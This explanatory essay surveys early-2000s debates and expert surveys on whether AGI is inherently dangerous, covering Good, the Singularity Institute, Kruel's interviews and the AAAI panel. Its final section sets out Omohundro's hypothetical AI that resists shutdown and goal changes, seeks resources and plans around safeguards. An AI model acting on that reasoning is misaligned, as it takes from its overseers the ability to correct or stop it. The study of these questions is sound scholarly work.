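# Early arguments that AGI is not inherently dangerous, and the comparison with fears of steam engines and computers

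## What was the disagreement about, and who took part?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a person. Nobody had built one between 2000 and 2013, but in those years people began to argue about whether it would be dangerous in a way that earlier machines had not been. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in San Francisco, warned that a badly designed AGI could end the human race. Many people who worked on AI thought this warning was mistaken, or at least greatly exaggerated. Some answered that a clever machine would have no ambitions, or that people could switch it off. Others thought other technologies were more worrying, or pointed out that earlier generations had also feared steam engines and computers.

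### The basic terms

Almost all AI programs of the time were "narrow". A chess program, for example, could only play chess. People who meant something broader usually spoke of "human-level AI", an awkward phrase because a machine might be far better than any person at algebra and hopeless at housework. Alexander Kruel, who questioned researchers by email for the community blog LessWrong, eventually asked about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. His description can serve as a working definition of AGI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), titled after Kruel's pen name, collects the questions.

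Superintelligence is the next step up, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The idea is decades older than the dispute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician working in Oxford, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its designers. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

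Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did not mean the idea of an intelligence explosion as a warning, or not mainly. But he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Both camps of the 2000s could claim him as a predecessor. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959, and notes that Alan Turing already expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control.

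Good's argument leaves open how fast the work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes twelve months to double its own ability at AI research. If the next doubling needs the same amount of work, the improved machine finishes it in six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole infinite series of doublings fits within two years. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes twelve months, and growth is steady rather than explosive. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows down. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the same opposing pressures of growing ability and growing difficulty. They said the rate of improvement was hard to estimate but guessed that it would be high, partly because computer hardware would probably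 be plentiful by the time anyone found the right software, so many fast copies could run at once. An explosion that takes hours to months, too fast for people to correct mistakes, became known as a "hard takeoff".

The Institute wanted to build "Friendly AI" instead, meaning an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans and stay that way while the AI improves itself. An "unfriendly" AI lacks such goals but need not be hostile. Staying Friendly is the hard part, because a self-improving AI might make a million changes to its own code, and none of them must go catastrophically wrong. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained their hope with a story about Gandhi. If he were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people killed. An AI that really preferred what is good for humans should likewise refuse to rewrite that preference.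 They therefore saw the task as choosing the right preferences at the start, and thought a separate conscience module added later would be no substitute. They did not claim that this would guarantee good results. Similarly, inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might show that it searches for winning positions, but could not show that it would beat Kasparov.

### The people

Most academic AI researchers worked on narrow problems and had little professional reason to think about AGI, but their scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. The panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI researchers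 openly found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. This may partly explain why talk of an intelligence explosion struck so many of them as odd.

A far smaller community was trying to build AGI. At its first conference, in Memphis in March 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro told attendees that the machines they hoped to build would need very careful design to be safe (transcript in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*). Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the conference proceedings and led an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, became the best-known builder to argue against the Singularity Institute. Goertzel (2010) recounts in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the Institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and that he held the title of Director of Research there for a while.

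The Institute's founders set out to speed up AI, but according to the encyclopaedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it turned to the risks from 2005. Its best-known figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder. It attracted readers who argued online and went to its annual Singularity Summits, where people who disagreed with it also spoke.

Technologists from outside AI also took part. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had spent his career on operating systems, networks and microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) remarked that in all that work he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He was unsettled by a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and looked forward to it. Joy's essay reached a wide public. Karin (2000), the director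 of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that July that it was "getting a lot of buzz".

### A short chronology

- April 2000: *Wired* magazine printed the essay in which Joy named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as threats to the species, chiefly because their products could copy themselves.
- July 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, on the 27th according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
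- 2008: Two papers gave the warnings their standard form. One was Omohundro's, which he had posted online in November 2007 (Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*). The other was a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*.
- 2008 to 2009: The AAAI panel conferred by email and phone, met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009, and issued an interim report that August.
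- October 2010: Goertzel published his essay against the "Scary Idea".
- 2011 to 2013: Kruel put his questions about AI risk to researchers and posted their answers.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the EA Forum notes in its entry on the organisation.
- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length treatment of the danger, which makes a convenient end to the period.

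In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 warnings about AI came from outside the field and seemed alarmist, perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

### Four meanings of "inherently dangerous"

People who argued about whether AGI was inherently dangerous meant different things by the phrase, even when they were on the same side. "Inherently dangerous" can mean that the machine would be hostile by nature, that it would do harm unless its makers took precautions, or, much more strongly, that it would do harm whatever precautions they took. Some people who granted that AGI was dangerous meant only that other people would misuse it, which places the danger in the user and amounts to saying that the machine is not dangerous in itself.

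Take hostility first. The AAAI panel traced fears of the "rise of intelligent machines" to popular novels and films about robots out of control, and it wanted to reassure the public. But Yudkowsky and colleagues also dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". Their worry was that human survival takes scarce resources for which an AI might have other uses. A critic who replied that machines would not hate us was denying something the Institute had already denied. (The panel did disagree with the Institute about more than this, since it also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.)

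Omohundro claimed that AGI is harmful unless someone takes precautions. In the published version of his paper, Omohundro (2008), he begins with a chess-playing robot and argues that even a machine with such an innocent purpose will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. He ends with how to design technology that leads to a good future. An engineer who says that AGI will be perfectly safe if people build it properly is therefore not contradicting Omohundro, though they may disagree greatly about how hard that is. Much of the serious argument was about this difficulty. Goertzel, for instance, accepted that AGI carried significant risks and could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that disaster was highly likely unless somebody first found a provably safe design.

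The view that precautions will fail in the end had fewer defenders. Joy found something like it in Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots eventually to succeed the human race. Moravec thought that governments could tax the robot industries and use the proceeds to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, so on his account precautions could only delay the outcome. Joy himself called for restricting the technologies. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Institute disagreed, arguing that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce and that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, so they favoured designing it well. Although the Institute raised the loudest alarm about AGI, it did not believe that AGI was inherently dangerous in this strongest sense.

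Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was skeptical about runaway machines but took seriously the risk that criminals or hostile governments would use AI, for example in computer viruses that could learn and reason about their targets. Goertzel was also "a lot more worried about nasty humans" with early AGI than about a hard takeoff. Neither the panel nor Goertzel thought misuse was the only danger, and the panel also asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave, to avoid surprises. Saying that people are the real danger doesn't answer someone who asks what an AGI would do when everyone involved means well.

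A further group denied that superintelligence was coming any time soon. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, mocked Kurzweil's forecasts, arguing that neuroscience and genetics kept finding more complexity in the brain and the genome than Kurzweil allowed for. If Horgan was right, there was no point in asking whether superintelligence would be safe. People in the debate often conflated the claim that it was not coming soon with the claim that it would be safe, but the first gives no reason to believe the second.

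### The reassuring arguments

The main arguments against alarm can each be put in a sentence.

- Intelligence and ambition are separate things, and a machine built to solve problems would have no wish for power or survival unless somebody gave it one.
- People build the machines and supply their electricity, so they can switch off any machine that misbehaves.
- Progress will be gradual, with time to notice mistakes and correct them before any machine becomes too powerful.
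- Nobody can prove a machine safe before it exists, any more than the Wright brothers could have proved the aeroplane safe, so the way to learn about safety is to build early systems and study them.
- The technologies to fear are those that copy themselves, such as engineered germs, and thinking is not copying.
- The likelier source of harm is people who use AI for bad ends.
- AGI is too far off to be urgent, and war, climate change and biotechnology have a better claim on public worry.
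- People once feared steam engines and computers as well, and the world survived both.

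## What did AI researchers say when they were asked about the danger?

Few AI researchers around 2010 published anything about whether AGI would be dangerous, so it is hard to tell how many held the reassuring views. The best evidence comes from a few occasions when somebody asked them. A blogger emailed a series of researchers, their own scientific society convened a panel, and two groups of academics ran questionnaires. None of these samples was close to random. Most of the people who answered the blogger thought extinction unlikely, though several also made worrying remarks.

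### Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and never got a reply. He then turned to researchers with many citations, people with a Wikipedia article, anyone he could find by searching for terms like "reinforcement learning", and people LessWrong readers suggested. One reader said he would rather ask the team behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, and Kruel replied that they were on his list, along with many hundreds of other researchers. His email, which *Interview series on risks from AI* reprints, described an informal interview for a community blog and said that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic role.

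Kruel (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, noted that most of the experts he had written to had not responded, and that a few had answered but asked him not to publish their answers. The research group AI Impacts later went through the whole series and counted 37 interviewees (*Kruel AI Interviews*, 2014). If Kruel sent 300 emails, that is a response rate of about 12%, and he may well have sent more. Some of the 37, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman, did not work on AI.

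Kruel also published some of the refusals without names, and they hint at what the majority who did not answer his questions thought. One researcher said he was a roboticist, not a futurist. Another said the company that had bought his firm forbade this kind of exercise. A third approved of asking experts for probabilities, but only if they knew the subject, and he said he did not. He added that he might say more in a bar. The most dismissive said AI was stuck until someone of the stature of Newton or Einstein came along, and that speculation about its impact was best left to science fiction writers. Kruel paraphrased four more replies. In one, a researcher called the people at the Singularity Institute thoughtful but naïve about human intelligence. In another, a researcher granted that an AI could in principle take over the world but thought people were much more likely to destroy themselves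 some other way first.

People declined to take part for different reasons, so it is not obvious which way their absence biases the results. Researchers who think the subject is silly may not bother to reply, which would make the sample look more worried than the field as a whole. Others may be privately worried but unwilling to say so in public, which would make the sample look less worried.

Kruel told readers that he wanted to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of AI risk. It is difficult to do both at once, because an email asking for someone's opinion may also change it. He asked LessWrong's readers similar questions, and told them in *Survey* that their answers would help the Singularity Institute judge how well it was communicating its message.

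### The trouble with the questions

Kruel first asked when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive. Pat Hayes, a researcher in knowledge representation (the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them), refused to answer because he thought the phrase meaningless. He wrote that intelligence, unlike sea level, can't be measured on a simple scale. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, made much the same complaint. Kruel switched to asking about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and added "or better, perhaps unevenly" after a reader pointed out that no machine was likely to match people evenly across all four.

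Kruel also initially asked whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly" before building it. One anonymous expert called the idea of a provably friendly system meaningless. Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University in Australia, observed that little is provable outside mathematics. Kruel eventually asked how important it was to research the risks, which people found easier to answer. Another early question, about how much money the problem needed, offered the options "less", "no more", "little more", "much more" and "vastly more". A reader noticed that three of the options were increases and only one was a decrease.

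The question about extinction had the worst problem. Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and explained in a note that he meant P(extinction | badly done AI), the probability of extinction given that somebody had already built such an AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of badly done AI this century, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if it came. The correct answer to Kruel's question is then 50%, while the probability that badly done AI is built and kills everyone this century is 5%. Many respondents seem to have estimated the second probability, or something in between, and there is no way to tell which from the number alone.

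Kruel's note also defined "badly done" oddly, as any AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". As Leo Pape, a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, pointed out, people cannot prove such things even about the simplest machines. Nearly every AGI would therefore count as badly done, even a careful and perfectly well-behaved one. A respondent who read the note closely would picture ordinary AGI instead of the botched job that the question alone suggested.

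Some readers were unkind to the people who answered, and one described Hayes as the most clueless of the bunch. Kruel passed on some reactions to these comments. One person was now thinking of withholding their answers, and another said "they think I'm an idiot". This can't have encouraged sceptics to take part in later rounds. Editors also disagreed over the wiki entry about the series, where one called the interviews "unreflective, poorly thought-out" before the phrase was removed.

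### What they said about extinction

The table lists the clearest answers. In later rounds, Kruel asked about AI "capable of self-modification" that could not be proved safe, instead of "badly done AI". He also added "within 100 years" to the question after Korb complained that the probability of human extinction at some time is 1.

| Respondent | Field | Question asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
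| Pat Hayes | Knowledge representation | Badly done AI | Zero |
| Monica Anderson | Founder of an AI start-up | Self-modifying AI | 0.00% |
| Nils Nilsson | Planning and robotics, Stanford | Badly done AI | 0.01% this century |
| Tim Finin | Computer science, Maryland | Badly done AI | 0.001 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Engineering, Sandia National Laboratories | Badly done AI | Under 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Theory of computation | Self-modifying AI | Near 1% |
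| Hector Levesque | Knowledge representation | Badly done AI | Low |
| Laurent Orseau | AGI theory | Self-modifying AI | Pretty low, if people take the risk seriously |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Machine learning | Badly done AI | Low for the next few months |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Badly done AI | Maybe 5%, maybe 50% |
| Donald Loveland | Automated theorem proving | Badly done AI | Ultimately 95% |
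| Michael Dyer | Language understanding | Self-modifying AI | No figure; survival is up to our "robot masters" |

(Finin's 0.001 is 0.1% if he meant a probability, as his other answers suggest.)

Others declined to give a number but were mostly calm. Paul Cohen, at the University of Arizona, said the probability was near zero from his perspective. Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than a self-aware AI was. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about machine ethics, found extinction unlikely but not inconceivable, and thought it would probably involve a military doomsday device if it happened. Pei Wang, who was trying to build AGI, did not think it made much sense to talk about probability here. AI Impacts concluded that most respondents found extinction from human-level AI implausible, which seems fair.

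Legg is the obvious exception among people who were actually building AGI. Kruel's wording for him was different again, asking about "negative" consequences, meaning extinction, and "extremely negative" ones, meaning that humans suffer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes his reply. For the period within a year of something like human-level AI, he gave a range from 5% to 50% and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. That seems to me the most honest answer in the series. The range is nearly useless as a forecast, but it describes the state of knowledge in 2011 rather well.

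Estimates of the danger depend heavily on the period they cover. Loveland's 95% and Nilsson's 0.01% differ by a factor of 9,500, yet the two men may have had similar expectations about the next few decades. Loveland thought humans were safe from an AI takeover this century. His 95% was for the very long run, and it included gradual evolution into artificial life as well as what people would normally call disasters. He even hoped that humanity would last long enough for another kind of intelligence to take over.

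Asking only about extinction hides other kinds of loss. Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, because he thought that any civilisation that avoids destroying itself will eventually build synthetic forms of its own intelligence. Gacs put the chance of extinction at about 1%, partly because he thought humans might become irrelevant and so not worth the trouble of eradicating. Both answers would look quite different in a survey about losing control of the future. Schmidhuber's answer, "low for the next few months", offers little reassurance, since he went on to say that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a working recipe, many people will run it with many different goals.

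Some researchers thought extinction was unlikely without believing that AGI was far away. Twenty respondents gave full forecasts of when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science and engineering, and AI Impacts reports medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Anderson gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2026, but put the chance of extinction at 0.00% because she expected people to be able to unplug any fallible machine. Levesque did cite slow progress, and John Tromp, who worked on algorithms and board games, refused to forecast beyond his own lifetime.

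Those medians are probably biased toward early dates. Of the 27 people whose predictions were detailed enough to use, AI Impacts classed 10 as AGI researchers, a far larger share than in the field as a whole. People choose to work on AGI partly because they think they can build it. A commenter on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* suggested that such people tend to think either their own approach will succeed within a few decades or no approach will for a long time.

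Several LessWrong readers thought the calm respondents did not know the relevant theory. One of them, Steve Rayhawk, persuaded Kruel to ask people whether they had heard of formal work on ideal AI designs, such as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be useful. Rayhawk suspected that researchers who thought only about ordinary machine-learning programs, which search within limits set by their designers, would find self-improvement absurd because it was absurd for the programs they had in mind.

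This was worth testing, but the results do not support it very well. Hayes replied that he knew the theory but did not consider it relevant to practical AI or expect it to produce any great leap. Schmidhuber, who had invented part of the theory, expected rapid self-improvement within decades. Perhaps people who found the theory exciting were more inclined to expect an explosion, but someone could clearly understand it and remain unimpressed.

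### Do Nilsson's numbers fit together?

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, took the questions seriously and gave a full set of numbers. He disliked the term "human-level intelligence" as much as Hayes did, but instead of refusing to answer, he substituted his own "employment test", which is whether AI can do about 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. He gave this a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

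Kruel then asked how likely such an AI was to improve itself to a massively superhuman level. Nilsson said 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. Almost nobody else in the early rounds gave estimates nearly that high. Finin, for example, said 0.01% within days and 1% within five years, and Hayes again said zero. Yet Nilsson put the chance of extinction this century at only 0.01%. Readers immediately noticed that this combination looked strange.

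Nilsson's estimates are consistent. He gave a 90% chance of capable AI by 2100 and a 90% chance of superhuman AI within five years after that. Multiplying these gives 81%, but the chance of superhuman AI by the end of the century is slightly lower, about 80%, because a machine that arrives in 2098 would not have its full five years. If the overall chance of extinction by AI is 0.01%, then the chance of extinction given that superhuman AI arrives is at most 0.01% divided by 0.8, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Nilsson therefore thought superhuman machines were very likely, quite possibly within days of human-level ones, and also very unlikely to wipe out humanity. He needed a strong reason to think such machines would be safe, and he did not give one.

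Nilsson may have expected people to take precautions. He wanted a little more money for safety research immediately, then much more and finally vastly more as AGI came closer. He also thought awareness of the risks was too low, and recommended an article by Omohundro. If 0.01% was his forecast of the risk after all that work, it makes more sense, although one failure in 8,000 would be an astonishing record for a new technology. But Kruel had asked about AI that was badly done. If Nilsson was answering that question, he can't have been relying on precautions.

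A LessWrong reader defended Nilsson differently, arguing that a machine that can do 80% of jobs might be a large collection of systems that only fill orders and drive lorries, rather than a single mind with wide-ranging goals. People who set out to automate production may also be less likely to create a rival than people who set out to create a superior being. This is a reasonable reading of Nilsson's employment test, but it is hard to reconcile with the 50% chance he gave of massively superhuman intelligence within days. Nilsson warned that his answers were perhaps hasty, and that may be the best explanation, since people often answer a list of questions one at a time without multiplying the probabilities together.

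### The panel at Asilomar

Kruel's respondents were individuals answering a stranger's email, while the AAAI panel had the backing of the field's official scientific society. The panel's members were generally more eminent. Besides Mitchell and Ng, they included Barbara Grosz of Harvard, the philosopher Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car had won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part. The panel divided its work among three groups, which studied long-term worries about control, disruptive changes that might come sooner, and ethics and law.

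The panel was sceptical overall about runaway machines, but some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish the forms it might take, so that people could judge more definitely how likely and how risky each would be. This is a more open position than Hayes's "ludicrous". Horvitz and Selman did not say how many members held each view, so overall scepticism could mean that 24 out of 25 dismissed the idea, or that 15 did.

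Rayhawk objected to the panel's conclusion on the same grounds as he had to the interviews. He asked how the academics imagined a future machine would plan, and how many of them knew of any published design that could reason about a plan like building another intelligence to act on its behalf. If they were all imagining slightly better versions of the programs in their own laboratories, their scepticism would apply to those programs, not to AGI. The interim report explained its reasons too briefly for anyone to check.

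The AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public, which gave it a reason to emphasise its doubts about disaster. One LessWrong commenter went further and imagined researchers telling a journalist that there was nothing to worry about, showing off a cute dancing robot and asking for more funding. That is unfair to the panel, which asked for research on several kinds of risk.

### Questionnaires at conferences

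In a more structured survey, published in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people connected with the 2009 conference on AGI. For the risk questions, respondents considered three possible creators of the first AI able to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough that a judge takes it for a person): an open-source project, the American military and a profit-seeking company. They then estimated the chance of an outcome bad for humanity in each case.

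Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% no matter who built the machine. Most of the others thought the risk depended on the builder, but they disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AI and others about the people in charge of it. So even at a gathering of people who wanted to build AGI, the reassuring view was far from universal. But 21 people is a tiny sample, and a "bad outcome for humanity" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

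The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups to assume that machines would some day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to Nilsson's employment test. Respondents then divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, which Müller and Bostrom labelled "existential catastrophe".

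| Group | Replies out of those invited | Response rate | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% is much higher than most of the numbers Kruel collected, but it depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups made up 36% of the people invited and 68% of those who answered, and they were also the most worried. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the figure to about 12%. This still assumes that the people who did not reply thought like their colleagues who did, which was not true of at least one, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A critic of AI since the 1960s, he refused to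 take part and called the questionnaire biased because he thought that asking about superintelligence in this way took too much for granted.

Still, the most-cited authors had no particular attachment to AGI, and those who replied gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8% and good or extremely good outcomes a combined 60%. A few answers of 50% could raise the 8% average even if everyone else said 1%. But the average suggests that leading researchers with a reassuring view usually thought AGI would probably be fine, and less often that the risk was zero.

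### How opinion has moved

AI Impacts has since run much bigger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Depending on how AI Impacts asked the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction.

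I think a change of mind in the field over twelve years explains only part of the difference between these results and Kruel's table, where most of the figures are 1% or less. AI Impacts asked about outcomes "as bad as" extinction, and someone like Dyer, who was certain that humans would lose their dominance, might well have given that a high probability. The samples also differ. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to do so. Wording matters too, since AI Impacts' own results ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how it phrased the question to the same population in the same year.

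Prominent people have become much more willing to give high estimates of the risk in public. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2023 that her chance of dying from AI before 2100 was about 20%, according to the website If Anyone Builds It. The site accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, so it probably favors quotes from people who are worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as 10% to 20%, and reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction and may include many other outcomes.

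Suspicions about motives have also reversed. Around 2010, people on LessWrong suspected that researchers played down the danger to protect their funding. In September 2026, a post by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger set off a public argument about extinction, and many people saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Axios pointed out that the company was weeks away from an IPO that could value it at $2 trillion.

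## Does a machine need ambitions of its own to be dangerous?

Pat Hayes, who put the chance of extinction at zero, told Kruel that he saw no reason to expect a manufactured system to have any emotional attitude towards people, friendly or unfriendly. He also didn't expect it to have political ambitions "unless we set out to construct such a thing", which as far as he knew nobody was doing. He compared a superintelligent question-answering system to an "unworldly boffin who just wants to be left alone to think" (boffin is British slang for a scientist), who doesn't care about changing the world and simply answers the questions people put to him. Hayes saw not even a slight inherent danger in such a system.

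With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Ambition and hostility come from evolution. Animals that competed for food, mates and rank left more descendants. Machines have no such ancestry, and making them more intelligent would not supply the missing motives.
2. A machine has only the motives its makers give it, and nobody is giving machines ambition or hostility.
3. A machine without ambition or hostility does no harm unless a person uses it to do harm.
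4. So a superintelligent machine would be safe in itself, and would just answer questions.

Versions of this argument were common. Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of game-playing programs, claimed in 1960 that machines have no will, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled hearing that his own warnings applied only to evolved systems. But those worried about AGI largely accepted the first premise. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that an evolved alien might well care about food, offspring or its reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. The disagreement was mainly over the third premise and, to a lesser extent, the second.

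### Machines that only answer

Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist who also answered Kruel's questions, gave the engineering version of Hayes's argument. He said that an agent is an abstraction of an animal, and that a general-purpose AI doesn't need to be an agent. It could be an ordinary computer that solves scientific problems on demand, without a robot body or the freedom to act by itself. He quoted Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, who in 2006 didn't mind if an AI was "unable to pass itself off as a rock star". Solomonoff hoped AI would bring a better understanding of how quantum mechanics relates to general relativity, cures for cancer and AIDS, and some very good superconductors.

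Ozkural was quite worried about agents, however. He thought that an agent with the seemingly harmless goal of learning as much as possible about the world might spread through the solar system in search of computing capacity. He doubted that any set of rules would restrain it, and advised people not to build fully autonomous agents. His reassurance therefore depends on people taking that advice.

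Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a related case in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that machine learning can enable a program to recognize a cat in a picture, but doesn't give it intentions or overarching goals. Brooks suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It starts on schedule, finds its way around furniture that has moved, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting grit. Yet it doesn't know that houses exist, and it treats a person like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions, a deep understanding of people, and hands or other tools good enough to outdo them. He expected all this to take centuries and told people not to worry.

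He was making two claims, that machine minds were centuries away and that they would be harmless. The first would be comforting even if such minds were bound to be vicious, so it doesn't support the second. The Roomba is also an awkward example of harmlessness. It has no malice and no understanding of people, but it keeps going until the noise falls below a threshold, and it treats a human foot like a table leg. This is a minor nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues were worried about the same indifference in something very powerful.

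### From a harmless goal to a harmful plan

Omohundro's 2008 paper on what he called the basic AI drives was a direct attack on the third premise. In the talk that went with it, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish it. He did not care what the goal was, or whether the system was a neural network or a theorem prover. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess, and the argument takes four steps:

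1. The robot chooses actions by predicting how much good chess will result from each.
2. Its predictions cover the real world, including what happens to the robot itself.
3. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess.
4. Actions that keep the robot running therefore score higher, by the robot's own standard, than actions that let somebody turn it off.

The chess robot has reason to stay switched on even though nobody has given it a survival instinct or a fear of death. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one the robot pursues because it helps with another goal. Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic, while adults at his lectures stood up red in the face and shouted at him. The robot also has reason to improve its own algorithms, copy itself, resist any attempt to replace chess with another goal, and acquire more resources if they would improve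 its chess. Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Engineers could therefore try to counteract them, but he thought the obvious methods would fail. Suppose the designers give a machine a kind of revulsion against changing its own code. If changing the code would still serve its main goal, the revulsion is one more obstacle for it to plan around, and it might build a second machine to do the work that the revulsion prevents. He thought it more promising to give the machine good goals in the first place. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that this was extremely hard, though simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in more complicated forms.

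Omohundro also needed a reason to think that real AI systems, which may be messy and inconsistent, would come to resemble his single-minded robot. He took it from economics, where a utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome given some action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

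expected utility of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

If the chess robot would play N more games when left alone, and somebody has a probability p of turning it off before it starts, removing that risk gains it p × N games on average. The gain may be tiny, but it is above zero whenever p and N are.

An agent whose preferences don't fit this pattern can make itself worse off by its own standards. Omohundro imagined somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, this person drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. If each trip costs $100 in petrol, they have spent $300 to return to where they began, and they would still rather be in New York. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for weaknesses like this in itself and remove them, so almost any sufficiently powerful AI would come to behave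 like a textbook rational agent.

This step is weaker than the chess example. Bostrom, who agreed with Omohundro's main idea, pointed out that an agent gains little from making its beliefs consistent if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit the inconsistencies, and that doing so has drawbacks. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower must hold back. He observed that people do not normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though most of their other plans go better if they do.

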